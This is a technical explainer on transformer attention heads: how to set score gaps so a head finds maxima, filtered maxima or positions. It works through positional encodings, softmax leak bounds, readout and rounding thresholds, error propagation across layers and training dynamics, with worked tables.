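Zhou and colleagues build the match term by making the query a one-hot vector. The key has an entry for every possible query, showing whether the token would match it, and the dot product selects the entry for the current query. One more dimension, with 1 in the query and $v_j$ in the key, adds $v_j$ to the score. Exercises published by Transformer Circuits, a site for interpretability research, combine two terms in the same way. Four dimensions favour tokens similar to the current one, another four discourage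 attention to the current position, and an adjustable factor balances them.

To check the construction on a small case, let the numbers run from 1 to 10 and look for the largest number with the same parity as the last token. Three dimensions are enough here. The query is (1, 0, 1) for an even token and (0, 1, 1) for an odd one. The key is $(20, 0, v)$ for an even token and $(0, 20, v)$ for an odd one. The list 8, 9, 3, 4 ends in an even number:

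| Token | Key | Score | Attention weight at a scale of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (20, 0, 8) | 28 | 0.982 |
| 9 | (0, 20, 9) | 9 | 0.000000006 |
| 3 | (0, 20, 3) | 3 | 0.00000000001 |
| 4 | (20, 0, 4) | 24 | 0.018 |

The head selects 8, although 9 is larger. If the list ends in 5 instead, the scores are 8, 29, 23 and 25, and the head selects 9. Zhou and colleagues assume a temperature of zero, so no attention leaks to lower-scoring tokens. At a finite scale, nearly all the leaked attention goes to other matching tokens, so the match term doesn't compensate for a small step between values.

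A match term of $|V|$ would already put every match at least 1 ahead of every non-match. Doubling it widens the range of scores, but leaves room for a default when nothing matches. In that case, the program by Zhou and colleagues returns a default value, whereas the scores alone would select the largest number in the whole list. We can fix this by always including an extra token that has a score of 15.5 and carries the default as its value. Its score is below that of every match (at least 21) and above that of every non-match (at most 10).

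If the condition is the same for every query, the match term needs no dimensions of its own. For example, to find the largest even number, we can keep the constant query and add 20 to the keys of the even numbers. This gives a rank-one table with unevenly spaced keys. A condition that depends on the query can pick the next larger number, which is useful for sorting. The value can also be a position. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) combines a match term with a tie-breaking term to select the latest matching token.

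Language models use both kinds of match term to filter lists. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of heads whose queries encode the condition in a form that also works on other lists and in other languages. In some situations the model instead checks each item in advance and stores the result with the item as a flag, which a later head can read from the key.

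### Numbers split into digits

All these designs assume one token per number. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Numbers with more than three digits take several tokens in all of these models.

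If each digit is a token, the list 19, 81 becomes 1, 9, 8, 1, and a head whose keys rise with token value attends to the 9. A digit's embedding doesn't include its place value, so an earlier layer has to assemble each number before a head can rank it. A model that masks later tokens can't do this before the number's last digit.

One attention head can combine the digits of a fixed-length number into a single value. If its scores rise by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for each place further left, the weights on the digits of 472 are in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, and the weighted average is 472/111, or 4.25. A second head can then rank these averages. But 91 gives 91/11, or 8.27, and would rank above 472 unless we pad it to 091. The averages for consecutive three-digit numbers also differ by only 1/111, so a score gap of 5 requires a key weight of 555, and each further digit multiplies that weight by about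 ten. Even then, the model has to write its answer one digit at a time and find the same number again for each digit. Zhou and colleagues leave the conversion of digits into numbers out of their library because it isn't clear that a transformer can do it with one algorithm for all lengths.

Trained models combine the pieces of short numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the preceding piece of a number from the vector at its last token with 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. Splitting numbers into several tokens modestly reduces accuracy. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), the best model with single-digit tokens found minima and maxima with 98.8 per cent accuracy, against 99.9 per cent for the best model with one token per number. For sorting,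 the figures were 92.7 and 98.0 per cent.

A model's vectors can encode a number's size without its attention scores ranking tokens by that size. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers, which it does correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. One head attends to the first number whatever its value and copies its size to the position of the second. The layers that process each position separately then compare the two sizes there, largely using 12 neurons. According to a summary in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-2 small works similarly when it completes a sentence with a year later than a given one, using attention scores to locate the given year and other layers to assess its size.

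With three numbers, Qwen comes closer to a max-finding head. At the second and third numbers, it computes a flag for whether that number is the largest so far, and at the last token a head attends to the position of the answer. Hindupur and colleagues haven't worked out how that head sets its scores, but they suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first positive one. This rule gives the right answer for the list 6, 8, 7, because 8 is the last number larger than everything before it. A filtered maximum could apply this rule in one step, with the flag as the match term and the position as the value.

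## Writing scores that pick out a position

A head can also score tokens by their place in the list. If the residual stream contains each token's position, the head can use its query and key matrices to compare positions and fetch whatever is at a chosen one. The score only has to rise with the value to find a maximum, but to select position 4 of 6 it has to rise up to position 4 and fall after it.

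### A score that falls with squared distance

Suppose the last token's vector contains a target position $t$, and every token's vector contains its own position $j$ and the square $j^2$. Queries and keys with two entries are then enough:

$$q = (2t, -1), \qquad k_j = (j, j^2), \qquad s_j = 2tj - j^2 = t^2 - (j-t)^2.$$

The term $t^2$ is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, and the weights depend only on the squared distance from the target. For $t = 4$ in a list of six, the scores are 7, 12, 15, 16, 15 and 12. Tokens one, two and three places from the target have gaps of 1, 4 and 9.

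At most two tokens lie at each distance, so at any length

$$S \le 2\left(e^{-\beta} + e^{-4\beta} + e^{-9\beta} + \dots\right).$$

At a scale of 3, the right side is 0.0996, so the leak is at most 9.1 per cent. A scale of 5.3 reduces this bound to 1 per cent.

If the values are the position numbers, the farthest value can be thousands away from $t$, so multiplying that distance by the leak gives a useless bound. Yang and colleagues prove that the output is still within $1.5e^{-\beta}$ of $t$, because the weights fall much faster than the distances grow. They use this result to recover a count $C$ from the average $C/i$ that a head computes over $i$ tokens. Dividing the query for $t = C$ by $i$ gives $(2C/i, -1/i)$. The scores still peak at position $C$, and the head can retrieve the count to within ¼. The division also shrinks the gaps between scores, so the score scale has to grow in proportion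 to the list's length.

The main drawback is the size of the numbers. Position 1,000 has a key entry of 1,000,000. In bfloat16, positions 999 and 1,000 both round to 1,000 and their squares both round to 999,424, so the two keys are identical and no score scale can separate them. Single precision stores the squares exactly up to position 4,096.

### Positions on a circle

Position vectors of bounded size avoid such large entries, but they put the positions closer together. Take $N$ equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and use the target's point as the query:

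$$p_j = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{N}\right), \qquad s_j = p_t \cdot p_j = \cos\tfrac{2\pi (j-t)}{N}.$$

The target scores 1. Since $1 - \cos x$ is about $x^2/2$ for small $x$, the gap to a neighbour is

$$1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{N} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2},$$

or roughly 0.00002 for 1,000 positions. Close to the target, this is the squared-distance score again, shrunk by a factor of $2\pi^2/N^2$. A leak of 1 per cent therefore requires a scale of $5.3 \times N^2/2\pi^2$, which is about 268,000.

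Hampe and colleagues place dictionary keys on such a circle and widen the score gap by adding a second circle. On the second circle, each step from one number to the next covers 88 times the angle, so direct neighbours are far apart. The keys with the closest scores are now 23 places away, because 23 steps on the second circle make almost exactly two full turns. They searched all pairs of frequencies for 1,000 numbers and found that 1 and 88 worked best. With their normalisation of the scores, the second circle raises the gap from 0.000010 to 0.007698.

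The table compares these encodings for a list of 1,000 tokens, without that normalisation. The sinusoidal encoding, from the original transformer, is a set of 256 circles whose frequencies fall from 1 radian per position to about 1/10,000. Its figures are for a head that compares all 512 entries.

| Encoding | Entries per position | Largest entry | Smallest gap | Scale for a leak of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
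| Position and its square | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5.3 |
| One circle | 2 | 1 | 0.00002 | 268,000 |
| Two circles, frequencies 1 and 88 | 4 | 1 | 0.022 | 280 |
| Sinusoidal | 512 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.77 |
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 11.5 |

A designer therefore needs large entries, a large scale or long vectors. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues also describe random vectors that are almost at right angles to each other, whose number of entries needs to grow only like $\log N$. They are shorter than one-hot vectors only when the list is long. With the constants they give and a guaranteed gap of ½, a million positions need vectors of about 2,800 entries, but a thousand positions need about 1,460, more than the 1,000 that one-hot vectors need.

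Michael Hahn proved a theorem in 2020 that shows why some quantity has to grow. It applies to transformers with soft attention, weights that don't depend on the input length, bounded position vectors, and no layer that can amplify a small difference without limit. In such a transformer, changing one of $n$ input tokens changes any output by at most a constant times $1/n$. A lookup's answer has to change completely when the token at the target position changes, so a transformer that performs lookups at every length must break one of these conditions. Yang and colleagues list four ways to do so: a score scale that grows with $n$, unbounded position vectors, rounding, and layer normalisation.

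### Layer normalisation and rotary encodings

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, a variant that rescales the vector without subtracting the mean. Current transformers usually apply one or the other to each token's vector before passing it to an attention head. If we store every entry together with its negative, the mean is already zero, so only the division changes the vector.

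Layer normalisation breaks the squared-distance score because it divides each key by its own size. Dividing every key by the same number would leave the peak in place. Scaling $(j, j^2)$ to length 1 turns the score into $(2t - j)/\sqrt{1 + j^2}$, which is highest at $j = 1$ whatever the target $t$, so the head would always attend to the first token. Points on a circle avoid this problem because they all have the same length, provided the rest of each token's vector also has the same size for every token.

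Merrill and Sabharwal's vector $(j, 1, -j, -1)$ uses the division instead. Only the vector's direction matters after normalisation, so a model that has computed only $j/n$ and $1/n$ by averaging gets the same result as one that has $j$ itself. The score is highest at $j = t$, but the directions get closer together as $j$ grows. The gap between the highest score and a neighbour's is about $2/t^4$, or $2 \times 10^{-12}$ at position 1,000, which is ten million times smaller than on the circle. The construction also needs to normalise these four entries separately from the rest of the residual stream, so Yang and colleagues add an extra matrix to the standard architecture.

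Rotary encodings put no position vector in the residual stream at all. They split each query and key into pairs of entries and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency $\theta_c$ for each pair $c$. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all work this way, according to Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*. They write the score of token $j$ for a query at position $i$ as

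$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \mu_c\, \nu_c \cos\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \phi^k_c - \phi^q_c\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\nu_c$ are the lengths of the query's and key's pairs before rotation, and $\phi^q_c$ and $\phi^k_c$ are their angles.

Positions enter this formula only through the distance $j - i$. A head can always attend three places back if $\phi^q_c - \phi^k_c = -3\theta_c$ for every pair, since all the cosines then peak at $j = i - 3$. The head needs several frequencies because a single cosine repeats. With a frequency of 1 radian per position, a token 44 places from the target is almost exactly seven full turns away and scores only 0.00016 below it (with pairs of length 1). To select an absolute position $t$, the query's angles would have to change with $i$, but the rotary encoding doesn't add information about $i$ to the residual stream.

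Rotation can also disturb a head that ranks tokens by value. If such a head uses the fastest pair, a score of 45 becomes −44.5 when the token is three places back. If it uses the slowest pair, with 64-entry keys and the usual base of 10,000, the same score falls by only 0.4 over 1,000 tokens.

### The latest token and the latest match

A causal mask hides all later tokens, so a score that rises with position selects the latest visible one. With a query of 1 and a key of $j$ at position $j$, the scores are consecutive integers. At scale $\beta$, the leak (the total weight on earlier tokens) is then below $e^{-\beta}$ at any length. If the model stores positions as $j/n$ to keep them bounded, the gap between scores is $1/n$, and the scale has to be $n$ times as large to give the same bound.

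The latest visible token is normally the current one, which the head already has as its query. To reach the previous token, we can use a stricter mask that also hides the current token, or the squared-distance score with $t = i - 1$. Yang and colleagues give a third method, in which one entry of the position vector alternates between −1 and 1. One head attends to the latest even position and another to the latest odd position. The first head therefore finds the previous token when the current position is odd, the second finds it when the current position is even, and the next layer selects the correct head's result.

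Often the head needs the latest token of a certain kind. In the flip-flop task, a model reads a sequence of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read, and at each "read" it has to give the most recently written bit. We can use the additive filter with position in place of value:

$$s_j = 2n P_j + j,$$

where $P_j$ is 1 if token $j$ matches and 0 otherwise. Take the six instructions write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, ignore 1, read. The scores are 13, 2, 15, 4, 5 and 6, so the head attends to the third instruction and outputs 1. If nothing matched, it would attend to the current token.

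The factor $2n$ guarantees that a token $k$ places from the latest match scores at least $k$ below it. An earlier match scores exactly $k$ below. A later token that doesn't match gains $k$ from its position but doesn't get the $2n$, so it scores $2n - k$ below. The scores therefore follow the ziggurat pattern, and the leak is at most $2e^{-\beta}$ at any length.

Dividing these scores by $2n$ bounds them, but the scale must then be $2n$ times as large. For a leak of 1 per cent among 1,000 tokens, the scale is about 10,600. An earlier solution of the flip-flop task by Liu and colleagues needed a scale of order $n \log n$. Yang and colleagues argue from Hahn's theorem that we can't expect a factor smaller than order $n$.

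### What a single layer can look up

Suppose a model has read A C D A and should predict C, because C followed A the last time. A head that does this is called an induction head. The latest-match score can't do it directly, because the query matches C's predecessor rather than C, the token to retrieve. An attention score depends only on the query's vector and the key's vector, and C's vector initially contains nothing about the A before it. The usual solution takes two layers. In the first, a previous-token head copies each token's predecessor into that token's vector. In the second, a latest-match head compares the query with those copies. The *Cookbook* cites a proof that a one-layer transformer would have to grow in proportion to the length of the input to do the same task.

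Hampe and colleagues find the same divide for dictionary lookup, where the input is a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the answer is that key's value. If each key shares a position with its value, one layer with hard attention, the circle encoding and four-entry vectors is enough. If they are in consecutive positions, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits of precision must be at least $\frac{1}{3} N \log N$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. This bound holds for soft and hard attention and for any position encoding of that precision.

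They also show that a layer of about this size can do the task by copying the entire list, with hardly any lookup. Its scores are logarithms of the tokens' index numbers, so the attention weights are proportional to those numbers. With one-hot position vectors as values, the head outputs a copy of the list, and later layers that process one position at a time find the answer in it. A second attention layer makes this copying unnecessary, and seven-entry vectors are then enough for any vocabulary, with precision that grows like $\log N$.

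Training gave matching results. With 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000, randomly initialised one-layer models with 16- and 32-entry vectors learned the shared-position task almost perfectly. Models with 4-entry vectors stayed close to chance, even when they started from the hand-built weights. In randomly initialised models with 8- and 16-entry vectors, the trained embeddings had a clear peak at frequency 1, so the models had learned something like the single circle. When keys and values were in consecutive positions, no model with a vocabulary of 1,000 reached 1 per cent accuracy. Even with 10 pairs and 20 possible tokens, the best average accuracy was 22 per cent.

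### Trained transformers and random access

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, or may find weights that work only at the lengths used in training. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, fine-tuned small language models to read a string of bits and write its running parity, which records after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. To compute each answer, the model uses its previous answer, which is the last token written, and the next input bit, which it has to find by position. They trained on 10 to 20 bits and tested on up to 60.

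The models failed on the longer strings. In a 40-bit example, a map of which inputs influenced each output was orderly for the first 20 outputs and scrambled after that. When Ebrahimi and colleagues interleaved the bits with the answers, so that the next bit was always the last token, the models generalised perfectly. They also generalised perfectly when a random word preceded each input bit and the same word preceded the corresponding answer. The matching words let a model find each bit by searching for a matching token instead of by position.

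Several controls support this explanation. Words that didn't match between input and output failed, as did a constant symbol, a repeating cycle of ten colours, and the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which were unfamiliar to the model after 20. Matching words also didn't help a model trained from random weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models learn to step from a matched word to the bit beside it during pretraining on language.

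Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to rotary encodings. The angles $\phi^k_c$ and $\phi^q_c$ depend on the tokens' content, so content shifts the distance at which a head's score is highest. In their alternative, PoPE, content sets only the lengths, and position alone sets the angles, apart from a learned constant per frequency. They tested both encodings on a task that requires access by content and by position. The model must find a given letter in a string of variable length, then report the letter a given number of places to its left or right. Two otherwise identical transformers reached 11 per cent accuracy with rotary encodings and 95 per cent with PoPE.

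Looking up an entry by its index is easier. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can compute on a range of tasks, including INDEX, where the task is to return entry $i$ of a list. Five of the theories predict that a transformer of fixed size can do this for lists of any length. One of the two that disagree models attention as a uniform average. The paper shows how much this leaves out by proving that, for a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter $m$, one softmax head needs vectors whose length grows like $m$, while transformers with uniform attention need exponentially long ones.

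In their experiments, four-layer transformers with rotary encodings learned INDEX at every size from 8 to 256. This is consistent with the 11 per cent, because each of these models saw lists of a single length, so a given index was always the same distance from the end, and rotary encodings express distance well. Combining lookups was harder. Models learned to retrieve two or three entries and check whether all or any of them were 1 only up to sizes between 16 and 64, and none learned to compute the entries' parity.

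Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on lists of up to 32 entries and tested them on lists of up to 256, with the range of possible indices limited. Some models generalised to the longer lists, including some with sinusoidal encodings. Pretrained language models did worse than the small specialised ones. With reasoning switched off, the five tested had some success on short lists, but none reached the 90 per cent threshold on INDEX at 128 entries. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved INDEX at that length but failed when it had to retrieve three entries and check that all were 1.

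## Deciding how sharp is sharp enough

A head that leaks attention can still lead to the right answer. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the next step, the readout, only has to recover the answer from that average. The required sharpness therefore depends on the readout. For lists of four whole numbers, one readout needs a scaled gap of 1.1 and another needs 5.7.

### Copying the token and taking the largest output logit

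Suppose the OV circuit adds each token's attention weight to that token's own output logit, and there is no direct path. If the maximum appears once and a number with gap $g$ appears $c$ times, their output logits are in the ratio $1 : c\,e^{-\beta g}$, because the softmax denominator cancels. The maximum therefore wins exactly when

$$c < e^{\beta g}.$$

If the maximum itself appears $m$ times, the limit rises to $m\,e^{\beta g}$. The rule compares the maximum with one other number at a time, so the total leak doesn't enter into it. Here are two lists, with each number scored by its own value at a scale of 0.5:

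| List | Weight on 9 | Highest total weight on another number | Answer | Weighted average of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 7 | 42.7% | 31.4%, on 7 | 9 | 8.11 |
| 9, 8, 8, 2 | 44.6% | 54.1%, on 8 | 8 | 8.37 |

The head gets the first list right and the second wrong, even though it puts less attention on the maximum in the first. The maximum gets $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the attention of an 8, so it outweighs one 8 but not two. The head also failed on the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with squared keys, because the gap of 0.56 let the 1 outweigh only one 0.

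More than half the attention on the maximum is always enough, since no other number can then have more. If a list has no repeats, any positive score scale works. To cover every list of $n$ tokens, we must allow for $n-1$ copies of the runner-up, which requires a scaled gap above $\ln(n-1)$. This threshold is about 1.1 for four tokens and 6.9 for a thousand.

High accuracy on random lists is weak evidence that a head is sharp, because a blunt head fails on few of them. In the max-of-4 task with numbers from 0 to 63, an ideal copying head with a scaled step of 0.5 between neighbouring numbers fails on 23,936 of the 16,777,216 lists, so its accuracy is 99.86 per cent. With a step between $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, it fails only on the 252 lists that contain three copies of the number just below the maximum, and above $\ln 3$ it never fails.

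Trained OV circuits may copy less evenly than this. Suppose that full attention to the maximum puts its output logit at least $A$ ahead of any other answer's, that full attention to a smaller number puts a wrong answer at most $B$ ahead, and that the direct path favours a wrong answer by at most $D$. The model is then right whenever $(1-\text{leak})A > \text{leak}\times B + D$, which gives

$$\text{leak} < \frac{A-D}{A+B},$$

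where the leak counts only attention to numbers below the maximum. Perfect copying has $A = B = 1$ and $D = 0$, which gives one half again. With $A = 10$, $B = 12$ and $D = 1$, the limit is 41 per cent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that all the leaked attention supports the same wrong answer.

In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues describe two common ways to use the output logits. A classifier takes the largest, while a language model applies a second softmax to turn them into probabilities. These probabilities also depend on how far the largest logit is ahead of the others. With 64 possible answers, the head above would give the correct answer for the input 9, 8, 7, 7 a probability of only 2 per cent. Multiplying the OV circuit by 100 raises this to more than 99.99 per cent without changing the attention.

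### Outputting the number itself

A model can instead carry the numbers as values and output their attention-weighted average, a regression output that should equal the maximum. It falls short by the leak times the attention-weighted average distance of the wrong tokens below the maximum. In the table, the list that the copying head gets right has the larger error, 0.89 against 0.63. Numbers far below the maximum also matter more here than for copying. The 2 in the second list receives 1.3 per cent of the attention but causes 15 per cent of the error, because it is 7 below the maximum.

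To find the sharpness needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$, let the scaled step between neighbouring whole numbers be $\delta$, and let token $j$ be $k_j$ below the maximum. For a list with a single maximum, multiplying out the softmax denominator turns the condition into

$$\sum_{j \ne \text{top}} (k_j - \varepsilon)\,e^{-\delta k_j} \le \varepsilon.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, each term is largest at $k_j = 1$ once the head is reasonably sharp. The worst list again consists of the maximum and $n-1$ copies of the number just below it, and its error equals its leak. The required scaled step is therefore $\ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$, the same formula as for a leak of $\varepsilon$. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires a scaled step of 5.7 for four tokens and 11.5 for a thousand, which is 4.6 more than is required for the copying head at either length.

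The requirement is higher because the output must be precise. If we can round the output to the nearest whole number, any error below ½ is harmless, and for lists of four or more tokens the requirement falls back to $\ln(n-1)$.

Real-valued inputs have no smallest gap, so no score scale can guarantee a small leak. The error is still under control. By Gao and Pavel's description of soft argmax, the average score equals log-sum-exp minus the entropy divided by $\beta$. Log-sum-exp is at least the maximum and the entropy is at most $\ln n$, so if each number is its own score, the output $r$ stays close to the largest number $x_{\max}$:

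$$x_{\max} - r \le \frac{\ln n}{\beta}.$$

A scale of 691 therefore keeps the error below 0.01 for any thousand real numbers. The evenly spaced list of a thousand numbers needed a scale of about 4,600 to reduce the leak to 1 per cent.

### Rounding in a later layer

When the correct value can only be one of a few numbers, a later layer can remove the error completely, so the head may not need to be sharp at all. For example, Yang and colleagues use a head that attends equally to every token so far to mark the first token of a sequence. The values alternate between 1 and −1, so the average is 1 at the first position and at most ⅓ at every later one. The next layer maps every average of ⅓ or less to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged.

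That next layer is a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Its basic operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a layer computes only continuous functions, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 and needs a ramp in between. To round bits, Yang and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34),$$

which is 0 up to ¼, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from ¾ onwards. If the target token holds a 1, the head outputs at least $1 - \text{leak}$, and if it holds a 0, at most the leak. A leak of up to ¼ therefore disappears entirely. We could allow any leak up to a limit $\lambda$ below ½, but the ramp's slope would have to be $1/(1-2\lambda)$. That is 2 for a limit of ¼ and 50 for a limit of 0.49.

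Yang and colleagues' *Cookbook* uses a scaled gap of $\ln 8N$, which makes its error bound, $2Ne^{-\beta g}$, equal to ¼, the limit for this rounding step. If the smallest gap before scaling is $\gamma$, multiplying the query matrix by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ makes the head work for every list of up to $N$ tokens. For one-hot position vectors and 1,000 tokens, the factor is 9.0. The exact condition, a leak of at most ¼, requires a scaled gap of only $\ln 3(N-1)$, or 8.0 in this example.

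Three possible values leave less room. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, build a transformer that checks whether brackets are properly nested. Each closing bracket attends to the matching opening bracket and fetches its type, a vector whose entries are −1 or 1. If there is no match, it fetches zeros from a starting token instead. Let $\rho$ be the weight on the target. The other tokens can move each entry by at most $1-\rho$ in either direction, so the possible outputs are:

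| True entry | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 − 2ρ |
| 0 | −(1 − ρ) | 1 − ρ |
| 1 | 2ρ − 1 | 1 |

These ranges don't overlap if $1-\rho < 2\rho-1$, which means $\rho > \tfrac23$. At $\rho = \tfrac23$, an output of $\tfrac13$ is ambiguous. It could be a 1 with the remaining third of the attention on a −1, or a 0 with that third on a 1.

Hayakawa and Sato design their recovery layer for a weight of at least ⅘, which leaves room for the ramps. Their architecture also normalises the vector inside the feed-forward layer, which rescales different inputs by different amounts. They add large constant entries to the vector so that the scaling factor varies by less than a sixth, which keeps the ranges separate.

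By the same argument, the leak must be below $1/L$ for $L$ equally spaced values. A lookup head that retrieves one of 64 numbers from a list of four therefore needs a scaled gap of $\ln(3 \times 63)$, or about 5.2. A max-finding head whose output we round to a whole number needs a scaled gap of only 1.1, because every wrong number is smaller than the right one and the much smaller ones get little attention.

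Rounding to more values also takes a larger feed-forward network. Yang and colleagues show that a network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ can round to $2^p$ different values only if $(2m)^\ell \ge 2^p$. This is because the network's output is piecewise linear with at most $(2m)^\ell$ pieces, and each value needs its own piece. Rounding to 1,024 values takes at least 512 units in one layer, or at least 16 in each of two layers.

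### When several imprecise heads follow one another

Suppose a first head computes the maximum of 5, 2, 9, 7 as a weighted average, 8.70, and a second head uses the result to look up position 9. With the squared-distance score, an error of $e$ in the target shrinks the gap to the nearer neighbour from 1 to $1-2e$, which is 0.4 here. At a scale of 5.3, the leak would be 1 per cent with an exact target, but with this error it is nearly 11 per cent. For the inputs 9, 8, 7, 7 and a scale of 0.5, the first head outputs 8.11, which is closer to position 8 than to position 9. The second head then puts 98 per cent of its attention on position 8, and increasing its score scale raises that share.

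Yang and colleagues prove a general bound with the same two ingredients. If the vectors entering a layer are off by at most a small $\epsilon$, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

$$K x_{\max}\left(n\,e^{-\beta g} + \beta\, x_{\max}\,\epsilon\right),$$

where $x_{\max}$ limits the size of the initial embeddings' entries and $K$ depends on the model. The first term is the new error from soft attention, which falls exponentially as the score scale grows. The second is the old error, and the score scale multiplies it. A sharper head is more sensitive to mistakes in its own scores.

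Errors can therefore grow exponentially with depth. If every layer triples the incoming error and adds 0.001, the error after six layers is 0.364, which exceeds the ¼ limit of the rounding rule. The residual stream doesn't reduce the error, since it carries the old error forward alongside each layer's output.

Rounding between heads stops this growth if the correct values come from a small known set. Yang and colleagues round after every logical operation, so their transformers for logical formulas keep exact truth values at any depth. They can't do this for hard-attention transformers in general, because the values needn't come from a finite set. For those transformers, the required score scale contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

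When several heads feed one comparison, the allowed error can be divided among them. To test whether $2a - 3b$ exceeds a whole number, where $a$ and $b$ are counts, Yang and colleagues would retrieve each count to within 1/20. The total error is then at most $(2+3)/20 = 1/4$, which the next layer removes by rounding.

A component can also give correct answers in a form that the next component can't use. Yang and colleagues give the example of an earlier transformer by Chiang and Cholak that decides whether a string has an odd number of ones. Its outputs for yes and no get closer together as the string grows. Their sign still gives the right answer, but a later component can't use them if it needs outputs a fixed distance apart.

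*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) takes similar precautions. It designs its transformers for hard attention but runs them with low-temperature softmax, and it adds rounding steps for binary values and position encodings. In trained models, imprecise arithmetic may matter less than other limits. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out the steps of a search, and the models failed when the text became too long. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference, but larger models handled longer texts.

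### Working out the required gap

We can now choose the sharpness of a head in three steps:

1. Name the readout, and write down when it gives the right answer in terms of the attention weights.
2. Find the worst list that can occur. For a max-finding head this is usually one maximum and as many copies of the runner-up as the task allows, placed where the step between neighbouring keys is smallest. If the scores depend on the query, check every token that can come last.
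3. Solve for the scaled gap, and add a margin for rounding and for errors from earlier heads.

These are the scaled gaps if the runner-up can fill the rest of the list:

| Readout | Formula | 4 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, largest output logit | ln (n − 1) | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Values −1, 0 and 1, weight of ⅔ | ln 2(n − 1) | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Bits, rounded at ¼ and ¾ | ln 3(n − 1) | 2.2 | 8.0 |
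| Bits, the *Cookbook*'s formula | ln 8n | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Whole number to within 0.01 | ln 99(n − 1) | 5.7 | 11.5 |

The gap must be strictly greater than the first two limits. If the task rules out repeats, the requirements are much lower. Copying then works at any positive scale, and the regression output stays within 0.01 at every length once the scaled step reaches $\ln 101$, about 4.6.

We can also use the formulas in reverse to find the longest list a given head can handle. The hand-built head for the numbers 0 to 9 has a scaled step of 5, and $e^5$ is 148.4. With a copying OV circuit, it finds the maximum of every list of up to 149 tokens. If it instead has to output the maximum to within 0.01, it always succeeds only on lists of up to two tokens.

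## Training a head until it becomes sharp

We chose the hand-built head's step of 5 ourselves. A trained head usually starts from small random weights, which give all tokens similar attention scores and nearly equal shares of the attention. Gradient descent then has to widen the score gap. It repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are.

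### The gradient on an attention score

If the score of token $k$ rises slightly, the weight of token $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial s_k} = \beta\, w_j(\delta_{jk} - w_k),$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Token $k$ gains weight, and every other token loses weight in proportion to what it has. Let $b_j$ be the rate at which the loss $L$ rises when token $j$ gets more weight. Adding up the effects on all the weights gives a formula that *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives step by step:

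$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \beta \sum_j b_j w_j(\delta_{jk} - w_k) = \beta\, w_k\Big(b_k - \sum_j w_j b_j\Big).$$

Gradient descent therefore raises a token's score if its value vector reduces the loss more than the attention-weighted average does, and lowers the score otherwise. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that this update has the same form as a reinforcement learning rule that makes an action more likely if its reward is above average.

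When the loss is the leak itself, the factor $w_k$ makes training push down mostly the runner-up. In this case $b$ is −1 for the top token and 0 for the others, so the gradient on a wrong token's score is $\beta\, w_k w_{\text{top}}$. For the list 5, 2, 9, 7, scored by value at a scale of 1, this gradient is 0.102 for the 7, 0.014 for the 5 and 0.0007 for the 2.

### Why learning slows down

As the head sharpens, the wrong tokens lose their attention, and the gradient on their scores disappears with it. Suppose there are two tokens, the scale is 1, and training adjusts the two scores directly. The gap then grows at the rate $2w_{\text{top}}(1-w_{\text{top}})$, and starting from equal scores it reaches $g$ at time

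$$t = g + \frac{e^g - e^{-g}}{2}.$$

The leak falls to 10 per cent after 6.6 units of training time, to 1 per cent after 54 units, and to 0.1 per cent after 506 units. The score gap grows only logarithmically with training time.

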